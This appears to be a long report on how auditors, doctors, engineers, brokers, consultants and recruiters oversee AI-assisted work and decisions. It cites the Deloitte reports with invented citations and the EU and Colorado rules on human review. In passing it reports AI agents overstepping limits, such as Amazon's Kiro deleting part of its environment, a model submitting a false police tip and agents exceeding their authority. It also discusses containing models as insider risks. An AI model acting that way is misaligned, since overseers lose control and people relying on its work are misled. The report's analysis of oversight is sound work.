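The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It has updated its standards for technology-assisted analysis, but CalCPA, the California accountants' society, notes that the changes do not specifically cover AI or how firms govern AI tools. Firms therefore assume that the older standards allow them to use AI if they validate it properly.

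In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said the PCAOB had fallen behind on AI and that firms needed clear guidance on validating it and documenting its use, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The law firm King & Spalding's *PCAOB SEIAG Meeting Highlights* reports that she and two colleagues told firms that month to expect guidance. But Fieldguide, which sells AI software to auditors, wrote in 2026 that the PCAOB had issued no standard or staff guidance specific to AI. It also mentions a worry among board members about "regulating by inspection", where firms learn what the regulator wants only when an inspector criticises them.

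The PCAOB's current chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). A firm cannot tell from this which part AI can do or how to check its work.

Professional bodies have filled some of the gap with guidance. An October 2026 practice aid from the American Institute of CPAs advises auditors to find out early how far a client relies on AI to prepare its accounts, since an auditor's AI may be checking figures that the client's AI produced (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). The international body that writes auditing standards published the first of four guides on AI tools in November, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026). The guide adds no new requirements. The guides on overseeing AI during an audit and monitoring it afterwards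 are not due until 2027.

### The accountancy bodies' draft

CCAB, the committee that represents five British and Irish accountancy bodies with 285,000 members between them, went further in June 2026. Its *Draft statement to the accountancy profession* (2026) would apply to accountants in business as well as auditors. It advises them never to take AI output at face value, always to check it against authoritative sources, and to tell clients in the engagement letter how they use AI.

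An accountant who gives a task to an AI agent would remain responsible for the result. CCAB wants accountants to limit what an agent may do, monitor it closely and be able to stop it, possibly with a "kill switch". Auditors must also stay independent of the companies they audit. If an auditor's agent started making decisions for a client, the auditor could end up auditing the results of those decisions. If safeguards can't reduce a threat to an acceptable level, the accountant must decline or stop the work.

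CCAB used several AI tools to help draft its guidance for accountants, partly to prompt discussion among them. Its ethics group and technical specialists then checked the text. The published version still has "the took" for "the tool" in its advice to explain a tool's limits, and "beach" for "breach" in its advice to make sure that agents do not breach professional principles. Language models seldom make such typing errors, so people probably introduced them while editing. The errors are harmless, but they show that mistakes can get past two groups of reviewers who know they are setting an example.

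The draft is stricter than the FRC's guidance on checking AI output. An accountant who followed it literally would verify all AI-generated data, while the FRC's contract example deliberately leaves most results unchecked. CCAB invited comments and planned to discuss the draft at an online event in September. The final version would be more useful if it explained when testing a tool in advance can replace checking each result.

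Neither document requires an exam. The FRC wants reviewers to be competent enough to find likely errors. In its report on the professional bodies, the FRC (2026) welcomed their work on guidance and syllabuses. Accountants' qualifying exams may therefore include more questions about AI, but that would do little for partners who qualified 20 years ago.

### Medicine: can the doctor see why?

In American medicine, whether a doctor can check a piece of software helps decide whether the government regulates it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including some software. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets four conditions:

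- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

If a program that recommends an antibiotic displays the laboratory result, the patient's allergies and the guideline it applied, the doctor can follow the reasoning and disagree. The doctor can't do that if the program displays only the drug's name. A program that looks for tumours in scans remains a medical device, however clearly it shows the basis for its results, because it analyses images.

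FDA guidance asks developers to describe the software's purpose, logic, data and test results in plain language, and to point out missing information about the patient. The FDA also considers urgency, because a clinician with only moments to act may not have time to review this information. In January 2026, it relaxed its guidance on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

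The exemption depends on whether a doctor *could* review the reasoning, and the FDA doesn't check whether doctors actually do. Large language models make this condition harder to apply because they can give a convincing explanation that does not reflect how they reached the answer. The doctor can confirm that the laboratory result is real and that the guideline exists, but not that either one determined the recommendation. An explanation can also fail to protect people from bad advice, as it did in the European experiment with bankers and recruiters.

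State medical boards license doctors and can discipline them. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards advised that doctors who use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations. The federation said doctors should be ready to give their reasons if they follow the AI and should document their reasons if they depart from it. This could give busy doctors a small reason to agree with the AI, because they have to write an explanation only when they disagree.

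Since September 2025, Texas law has required health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review all the records the AI creates and to tell patients about its use. This makes clear how much they must review, but a doctor can review every record without reading any of them closely.

Britain's General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI. Medical boards act mostly on complaints, so they will rarely hear about a wrong AI recommendation that a patient never noticed. Medical licensing generally does not test whether a doctor can recognise an AI's mistake.

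### Engineering: a seal requires more than a final check

American states license professional engineers, who put a personal seal on plans for structures such as bridges. The seal means the engineer prepared the work or had "responsible charge" of it. A model law that many states draw on defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision.

The National Society of Professional Engineers interprets the term strictly: the engineer must be involved from conception to completion, and reviewing finished drawings without taking part in the design is not enough. An engineer who gave an AI agent a brief for a retaining wall and then checked the finished drawings, however carefully, would probably fail the society's test. To pass, the engineer would have to settle matters such as the soil conditions and the loads, choose between possible designs and check the calculations along the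 way. The society's position is not law, and state definitions vary.

Its ethics board applied these ideas to AI in a hypothetical case in 2024. An engineer used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to prepare plans for changes to a client's groundwater system, gave them only a high-level review and sealed them. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local rules required. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the tool itself.

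Of the four fields, engineering is the clearest about when a person must be involved. This helps in practice because an engineer who chose the assumptions knows which ones could make the wall fall down. The requirement will become harder to defend if agents start to make better design decisions than the engineers supervising them. A second engineer's independent calculation might then be more useful than the first engineer's constant involvement.

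The seal also protects fewer people than it appears to, because many American engineers work without a licence. States commonly exempt those who design products for a manufacturer. Building officials usually check sealed plans against the building code, but licensing boards rarely look at how an engineer produced them unless someone complains. The licensing exams do not separately test an engineer's ability to supervise AI.

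### Brokerage: opening a message is not reviewing it

Firms that buy and sell securities for American clients answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to make sure the firm follows the law. Firms must write down their procedures and appoint registered principals, supervisors who are licensed through a separate exam.

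Part of the rule concerns the firm's "associated persons", a term that covers the firm's people but not its software. An AI agent can't register with FINRA or take its exams. But firms must also supervise the types of business they do, so the rule still applies when an agent recommends an investment or places an order. FINRA confirmed in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

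If an AI assistant drafts an email recommending a fund to a retired client, the email must be fair and balanced, the recommendation must be in the client's best interest, and the firm must keep a copy. Firms may choose which messages to review based on risk, so a principal does not have to read every email. When someone reviews one, the firm must record the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken. FINRA says that merely opening a message is not a sufficient review. A supervisor can delegate the review but remains responsible for it.

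That is unusually specific, and other professions could copy it. A record that a doctor opened an AI-written note, or a partner an AI summary, is equally poor evidence that they thought about it.

Some firms also use AI to supervise employees by screening their messages. FINRA expects these firms' procedures to address the model's accuracy and reliability. Otherwise, an unreliable screening model could approve the output of another unreliable system.

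In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed their authority or take so many steps that nobody can trace a decision. It suggested that firms consider where a person should step in, limit what agents can access and monitor what they do. These suggestions aren't new rules, but they matter because a review at the end of the day can't undo a sale. If an agent misreads an instruction and sells 300 clients' holdings, checking a sample of its trades might reveal the mistake, but the clients may already have lost money or owe tax. Brokers with direct access to exchanges must already use automatic controls that block certain orders before they reach the market. Similar limits on agents would probably protect clients better than asking a supervisor to watch more closely.

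FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission routinely examine firms, so they can ask for evidence of supervision before a client complains. But a principal does not have to pass a separate exam on supervising AI.

### What "accountability is unchanged" leaves open

The FRC states that accountability for AI-assisted audits "remains unchanged" and that the human auditor is always accountable. Its chief executive, Richard Moriarty, says in City AM's *AI will not replace auditors' judgment, says regulator chief* that the regulator's role is to regulate the people accountable for algorithms, not the algorithms themselves. This principle is useful because it stops anyone from blaming the software, but it doesn't tell auditors when they have checked enough.

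Suppose a firm decides it can tolerate ten undetected errors in every 1,000 AI summaries. The same partner is accountable for all of them, but how much checking is needed depends on the tool.

| Summaries with an error | Share of errors that reviewers must catch |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 2% | Half |
| 4% | Three-quarters |

The firm needs to know how often the tool is wrong and how many of its errors the reviewers catch to use such a table. Without those figures, the partner is accountable for an unmeasured risk.

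The FRC leaves the amount of checking to professional judgment, and there is a good case for this. A rule that auditors must recheck 10% of all AI output would waste time on a tool that adds up columns and give false comfort about one that helps value a failing business. Any fixed number would also go out of date as the tools improved.

Auditors may not learn whether they checked enough until something goes wrong. The law firm DAC Beachcroft expects that auditors will have to show reasonable due diligence, validation and monitoring before and during their use of AI. An investigator who already knows which figure was false may find it hard to judge fairly what was reasonable beforehand. A firm could protect itself, and do better work, by recording in advance how many errors it will tolerate, how it tested the tool and what result would make the firm stop using it.

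The firm that makes this judgment also pays for the checking. The FRC expects AI to put pressure on traditional audit fees. A client who learns that AI now summarises the board minutes may ask for a discount, and the firm could easily cover it by cutting the hours an auditor spends reading those minutes.

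## Who checks AI-assisted work that needs no licence?

Most office work needs no licence, so no outside body decides who may check AI output or tests whether they can do it. The worker who used the AI checks the result first, if anyone does, and a manager may look at it later. Company policy, client contracts and fear of public embarrassment have to take the place of a licensing body. Software has the best checks because programmers can run their code and see whether it fails. Checks are weaker in consulting, where in the best-known cases outsiders found errors that the firm and its client had missed.

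### What workers say they do

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. Among employees, 58% said they used AI at work, but only about 40% said their employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Most users relied on free public tools rather than ones from their employer. Nearly half admitted using AI in ways that broke company rules, and 66% admitted relying on its output without evaluating it.

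The last figure may overstate the problem, because it doesn't show how often people skipped the check, and some answers, such as a synonym for "important", don't need one. But 56% also said that AI had led them to make mistakes at work, so some of the output did need checking. The survey is nearly two years old, and the tools and company policies have changed since.

Sometimes a colleague does the checking. In 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but has little substance. Forty percent said they had received some in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took almost two hours to deal with.

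Clients may not know there is AI output to check. State of AI cites a 2025 survey of 657 in-house lawyers in 30 countries, run by their professional association and the legal software company Everlaw. The survey found that 60% of corporate legal departments did not know whether their outside law firms used generative AI on their work. Clients who don't write contracts for a living probably know even less.

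Employers' policies typically leave the checking to the user. Australia's Department of Finance, for example, tells its staff to verify AI output and holds them accountable for how they use it, according to RIMPA's *Australian Department of Finance Releases New Guidance* (2026). IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that staff must also disclose AI use when it significantly influences a decision on policy, advice or operations. A manager can't easily enforce such rules, because a fluent memo looks much the same whether or not its writer checked the facts. Writers could help by marking the facts they verified and saying how, so that the manager can test a few.

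### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

When Deloitte wrote its A$440,000 review of the IT behind Australia's automated welfare penalties, it had a policy on AI, an expert team and a client that expected "the highest level of quality assurance". The report still contained invented references, which Chris Rudge noticed. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released letters under freedom of information law, and these show how the references got into the report and how the client found out.

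On 22 August 2025, after Rudge had alerted the media, a department official sent Deloitte a journalist's questions and asked for a reply the same day. The report cited two works by Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist. Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles and a book on the Australian constitution, so the references would have looked plausible to anyone who knew her name. Another footnote cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to support a principle of software design. The article argued against imposing excessive conditions on people who receive welfare, which someone would have had to open it to discover.

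The report invented the judge's words and misdescribed the court case, which concerned an earlier automated welfare scheme. Rudge told the Associated Press that he spoke up because the report was "misstating the law to the Australian government".

In early September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case "for formatting purposes" and to complete and format citations. Deloitte conceded that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had approved AI for a different task, analysing the system's code. A language model may invent the missing words when asked to complete a half-finished citation, but staff may have thought that formatting was too trivial to need permission.

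Deloitte also told Finance that it had explained the cause of the errors to the employment department. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, disputed this in a letter on 9 September. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI. Deloitte acknowledged that its staff had not followed its policy on telling clients about AI use.

Rishniw demanded back the final instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11 or about 22% of the contract, and Deloitte repaid it. Senator Barbara Pocock of the Greens wanted the full fee repaid. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), the corrected report, dated 26 September, disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI. Deloitte's letter about the changes describes this disclosure as a record of the *approved* AI use on the technical work. The letter lists no disclosure of the citation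 work that had probably caused the errors.

Deloitte and the department maintained that the findings still stood. A critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust the recommendations, because AI had done the core analysis. That claim goes further than the letters, which describe AI as helping with code and footnotes. But the department had paid for independent assurance, and Deloitte's own chief risk officer oversaw the review that cleared the findings.

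The department could have looked for errors by checking a few footnotes before publishing. It could not easily have supervised the work in progress, because the client is paying for an independent view. A supplier in a government consultancy normally works without the client's direct supervision, according to the Department of Finance's *Use of consultants* (2026).

The refund was small for a firm of Deloitte's size, equal to about 0.03% of the A$336.4 million in federal contracts it was awarded in 2024–25, 349 in all. The Department of Finance learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). By December it was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports. The government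 also publishes reports of breaches of its supplier code of conduct, but they cover only consultancy contracts of A$2 million or more, which excludes Deloitte's welfare contract. The first three reports listed no breaches, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026).

### A health plan in Newfoundland

In November 2025, The Independent, a local news outlet, found false citations in a 526-page health staffing plan that Deloitte Canada had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The provincial government had paid nearly C$1.6 million for the plan and published it in May. Some of the invented papers were cited to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). One listed the nursing researcher Gail Tomblin Murphy with six co-authors, only three of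 whom she had worked with.

CTV News describes an invented article about the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers locally instead of overseas. A province short of doctors and nurses needs reliable evidence on that question. Deloitte said that it had not used AI to write the plan, only to support "a small number of research citations", and that it stood by its recommendations. But if a source for a conclusion doesn't exist, the firm ought to show what else supports the conclusion.

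False citations had already turned up in the province's ten-year education plan. Its authors said the errors had probably been added inside government after they submitted their draft, and the education department appeared to confirm this, according to Brake (2026) in *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. An author's final check can't catch errors that other people introduce later.

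Because Deloitte is also an accounting firm, the province's accounting regulator opened an investigation into the health plan, but in May 2026 it wrote that it could not proceed. The province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., which is not registered with the regulator, and not with Deloitte LLP, according to an article carried by FIPA, a Canadian group that campaigns on privacy and access to information. A firm with many licensed accountants can therefore sell advice that their regulator cannot investigate. *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that internal emails revealed Deloitte had helped to draft the government's response to the investigation by The Independent.

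### New rules for buying advice

The Canadian Press found that the province's 2023 contract with Deloitte did not mention AI. Ten days after the news broke, the province added AI provisions to its contract templates, and in January 2026 it introduced new bidding forms. Suppliers must now declare every intended or potential use of AI. The province may approve, refuse or audit that use, and can order a supplier to switch off AI features. Alberta asks suppliers to document their AI use in case of an audit, but as of March 2026, Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no such provisions.

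Australia's federal government planned similar rules. Its *Appendix A* would require firms on its main consulting panel to disclose planned AI use by the end of 2025, with new contract clauses to follow in early 2026. Consultants would remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI, according to Oberon Review.

An Australian model clause goes further and requires suppliers to get an agency's written approval before using any AI. The law firm Mallesons warns agencies not to copy the clause unthinkingly, because it is so broad. Many search engines and word processors now include AI, so applying the clause literally could lead to many pointless requests for approval. Terry Flew, who co-directs an AI governance centre at the University of Sydney, told Ara that banning AI in documents is impossible but that governments can set terms in their contracts.

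Those terms also need to settle who is responsible for errors. HWL Ebsworth's *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026) criticises a clause in which the supplier does not promise error-free work. The law firm's replacement requires the customer's consent to AI use, including by subcontractors, and makes the supplier fully responsible for the result. Without such a clause, a disclaimer can leave the client to check the work. In September 2026, the mayor of Wellington, New Zealand, alleged that AI had written "large chunks" of a $435,000 Deloitte report on council staffing that counted some staff twice. According to Cross's *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (2026), the report included a warning that its assumptions needed validation and that readers should not rely on it for decisions.

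Disclosure alone does not catch errors either. Deloitte's A$166,000 study for Western Australia on merging three universities disclosed that generative AI had helped to gather research, summarise information and proofread, but it still cited sources that do not exist. A Reddit post drew attention to them in October 2026, and Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) credits "internet sleuths" with the discovery. Guardian Australia then found that the study gave the total of two costs as A$399 million when they add up to A$659 million, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*. It isn't clear whether AI or a person made this error, which adding the costs in a spreadsheet would have revealed.

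HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors* reports that the state demanded a full refund from Deloitte and soon afterwards suspended the firm from most government work for three months. Losing three months of contracts probably costs a firm more than repaying part of one fee, so a suspension is more likely to make it pay for checking.

### Why software is easier to check

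Software companies commonly check new code in three ways. In code review, a second programmer reads each change before it goes into the main program. In testing, the company runs the program on examples with known answers. In a staged release, the company gives the new version to a few customers first and watches for problems.

Suppose an AI assistant writes code that should take 10% off orders of $100 or more, but the discount starts only above $100. A reviewer could easily miss the mistake. A test that submits an order for exactly $100 and checks that the price is $90 will fail every time until someone fixes the code. The company can run that test automatically, alongside thousands of others, after every later change, but nobody can test a paragraph about welfare law this way.

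If the mistake gets past the tests, a staged release can limit the damage. The company might send the new version to 1% of customers, compare their complaints and failed payments with everyone else's, and restore the old version if something looks wrong. Consultants don't have this safeguard because they can't take back a report once clients have read it.

Still, tests catch only the problems that somebody thought to test for. If an AI system writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed only 39% of the defects that automatic checks had missed. Restoring an old version won't bring back deleted data or recover a customer's leaked address. Consultants could copy some of these methods, such as using software to recalculate every total and look up every reference, but a person would still have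 to read the sources.

American programmers rarely need a licence. NCEES, the body that writes the country's engineering licence exams, introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it after April 2019. Only 81 people took it in five sittings. Employers did not require the licence, so few programmers had a reason to take the exam.

Some companies may instead be having senior staff check AI-assisted work. Amazon's shopping site failed several times in one week in March 2026, once for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that an internal briefing note mentioned a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Fortune (2026), Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that more senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes.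 But Tech Brew (2026) reports that an Amazon spokesperson disputed the account of a new review process, so it is uncertain what the company adopted.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code did not cause it. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports Amazon's explanation that an engineer had acted on inaccurate information. A senior colleague who only checked the code for bugs might have approved that change. To catch the mistake, they would have needed to ask why the engineer wanted to make it. A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes would also require more reviews as AI came to assist with nearly every change, which could lead to approval fatigue.

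### Treating AI models as possible insider threats

On 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced AI models as potential insider risks, like trusted employees who might go wrong. "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," he wrote, according to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*. AI companies had recently disclosed several incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case.

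Many firms already forbid one employee to both request and approve a payment. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* reports that Nadella wants a similar separation for AI models, which might, for example, be allowed to recommend a transaction but not to approve or execute it. A company using the model would enforce these limits outside it, so they would hold even if the model ignored its instructions. An authorised person could also pause the model mid-task with an "emergency brake". He also proposed tamper-proof records of what agents do, independent audits and using more than one model for critical decisions.

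The limits on access are probably more useful than the brake, which works only if someone notices the problem in time. An agent could email every customer before anyone stopped it. Tech Brew describes a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage in December by deleting and recreating part of its environment. Amazon blamed human error, but a limit on what Kiro could delete might have prevented the outage either way.

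The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* points out that Nadella was giving a personal view, not announcing a Microsoft policy or product. He set no standard or timetable. Microsoft sells AI to companies and could also profit from selling them the means to contain it. The proposal makes most sense for agents that can spend money or change records.

### When light checking is enough

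There is a good case for checking lightly when mistakes cost little and are easy to undo. Suppose checking a set of AI-written meeting notes costs $10. The AI gets something important wrong in 2% of sets, and the checker catches half of those errors. The firm then spends $1,000 on checking for each error it prevents. Unless such an error typically costs more than that, it makes sense to skip the check and let the people who attended the meeting correct mistakes when they see them.

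This reasoning works less well when errors surface late or harm people outside the firm, because the firm may then not count most of the cost.

| AI-assisted work | Who might notice an error? | How soon? | Who could be harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | People who attended | Days | The team |
| Code for an online shop | Customers, monitoring software | Minutes to days | The firm and its customers |
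| Marketing report | A sceptical reader | Weeks, or never | Anyone who relies on it |
| Workplace safety policy | An inspector or an injured worker | Possibly years | Workers |
| Public staffing plan | Journalists and researchers | Months or years | Patients and taxpayers |

Errors in marketing material can still do harm after the publisher takes the page down, because others may already have used it in their work. In May 2026, EY's Canadian firm withdrew a report on loyalty programmes after the AI-detection company GPTZero found made-up data and a citation to a McKinsey report that does not exist. EY said the report had no connection to client work. GPTZero's researchers argued that false information from a well-known firm can mislead later researchers, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*.

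Administrative documents can do more direct harm. In September 2026, WorkSafeNB, the workplace safety regulator in New Brunswick, Canada, warned employers about common errors in AI-written safety policies. "Using AI does not replace your duty to exercise due diligence," it said, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026). A policy might omit the step of cutting a machine's power before cleaning it. The manager who approved the policy may never go near the machine, and the omission could go unnoticed until a worker is injured.

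Firms can also misjudge the stakes of a task by considering how dull it is rather than how people will use the result. Deloitte's staff in Australia used AI to tidy footnotes, and the government received a false account of a court case. In Newfoundland, the province had commissioned the plan to guide ten years of hiring, and about six months passed between its publication and the first news of its false citations.

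## What do laws require when AI helps decide about people?

Recruiters don't need a licence, but several laws apply when they use AI to choose among job applicants, because the result can keep someone from getting a job. Depending on the place, the applicant may get a notice, an explanation or a second review by a person. Few of these laws specify how careful the recruiter's first review must be. The EU's main rules don't start until December 2027.

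A company might receive 300 applications for one job and use software to score and rank the applicants. A recruiter then spends two and a half hours reviewing the applications, thirty seconds on each, with the score on the screen, and picks 20 applicants to interview.

### The EU's rules for overseers

The EU's AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It makes an exception for tools that only do preparatory work for a decision, unless they profile people, and scoring applicants on their suitability is almost certainly profiling. The Act applies whether or not a recruiter is involved.

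Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, which must either build oversight measures into the product or tell the employer which ones to put in place. The Act leaves the details open. For a ranking tool, the provider might show the qualifications behind each score, warn that the tool handles career breaks badly, and let the recruiter ignore the ranking. One person is enough to check a job application, but for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

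Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. A recruiter who needs a manager's permission to depart from the ranking probably lacks authority. Support ought to include enough time, though the Act sets no minimum. The Act also doesn't require overseers to pass an exam, even under its separate duty on AI literacy.

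The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using such a system on them, and inform its workers and their representatives before using one in the workplace. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and similar uses, after work on the supporting technical standards fell behind. The delay gives companies time to prepare but leaves applicants without the protection for another 16 months.

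EU data protection law already restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing when they seriously affect someone. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A rejected job applicant could try the same argument about a ranking that a recruiter merely approved, but would first have to find out how the recruiter used it.

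### Colorado's three steps

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. That law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms and to assess their systems every year, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Legislators dropped both duties but kept rights for the person affected.

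Before the AI influences a decision, the employer must tell applicants about it, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the employer rejects someone, it has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the AI's part in it, and to explain the applicant's rights. The applicant can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, though the employer has to offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

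The statute defines meaningful human review in some detail. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, change or override the decision
- have training for the review
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors

Primary evidence presumably means the résumé or work sample itself, rather than the AI's account of it. This is a good definition, but it applies to the review after a rejection, not to the recruiter's first thirty seconds with an application.

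Colorado's Department of Law adopted rules on 19 November 2026. The factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable include possible harm to the person, cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence. The last factor is a little odd, since a company that never trained any reviewers could cite the lack of them as a reason to decline.

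In the running example, cost would be a weak excuse. If 28 of the 280 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes, the company would spend a little over nine hours on them, or about $470 at $50 an hour.

Timing may be a bigger problem for applicants. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, the company must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" with it. An applicant who learns of the AI's role on day 30 and immediately asks for a review might not get the result until day 75, when someone else may already have the job.

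Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. If a violation can be fixed, the company normally gets 60 days to fix it before enforcement, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. Applicants can't sue under the Act, though they can still sue under discrimination law. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

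Enforcement may also start late. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask the court to block the Act, and that the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the 28 days run from 19 November, they end on 17 December. The rules become final 20 days after publication. A company that ignored the law on 1 January would be breaking it, but probably wouldn't be penalized for some time.

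### When does a score count as influence?

An applicant in Colorado gets these rights only if the AI "materially influenced" the decision, which means that its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. The applicant can't know how the recruiter decided, and an employer could claim that the recruiter had decided before noticing the score.

The Department of Law tried to solve this with a presumption, an assumption that stands unless the employer disproves it. In August it published two versions and asked the public to choose. They differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut, according to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog. The October draft used the version easier on employers. It presumed that an output had influenced the decision if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it.

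The US Chamber of Commerce objected that the last condition confused correlation with causation (Crenshaw, 2026). It argued that a trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as the AI would trigger the presumption, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". It also argued that the condition would weaken the incentive to have people review decisions at all, and that it conflicted with the statute, which requires the output to affect the outcome.

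A match between a recruiter's decision and the software's recommendation is only weak evidence that the recruiter copied it. Suppose the software recommends rejecting 90% of applicants, and a recruiter who never looks at its advice also rejects 90%. Even if their judgments are unrelated, they will agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A recruiter who copies the software will agree 100% of the time. If we start with a 50% estimate that the recruiter copies, seeing one match raises it to only about 55%. If the software and the recruiter are both good at the job, they will agree even more often, and a match will be even weaker evidence of copying.

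But the presumption also determines who has to produce the evidence, and there is a strong case that it should be the employer. The company has the logs, the recruiter's notes and the instructions it gave, while the applicant has only a rejection email. Recruiters may also sincerely but wrongly believe that they decided independently. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, some people followed the AI's advice even though they rated it as poor. An employer that fails to rebut the presumption has to give the applicant a notice, an explanation and perhaps a review, but it isn't guilty of discrimination. These duties seem modest, even for an employer wrongly presumed to have relied on a tool it chose to use.

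Crenshaw's argument from the statute is weaker, because the legislature expressly allowed the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" with presumptions. Crenshaw also wrote that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the AI.

The final rule appears to drop the matching condition. As Staney quotes it, Rule 6.2 presumes influence if the tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) lists two further triggers: using the output to filter or narrow the information considered, and using it to decide without meaningful human involvement. On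 this reading, the presumption still applies when a recruiter sees a score and disagrees with it.

That is broad but not unreasonable, because a company would have little reason to use a tool that made no difference to its decisions, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) remarks.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. Employers can rely on evidence that the person deciding independently analysed substantial other information, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise.

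They can also point to a decision that went against the AI, but this is the least convincing item on the list. An employer could have its recruiters overrule the ranking occasionally just to create a record. Even frequent disagreement doesn't prove that recruiters are judging independently. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, professionals often rejected biased advice, but it still changed whom they favoured. A record of what the recruiter read, and when, would be better evidence.

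Consumer groups wanted more. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two others in urging Colorado to strengthen its rules.

### Where human involvement takes a tool outside the rules

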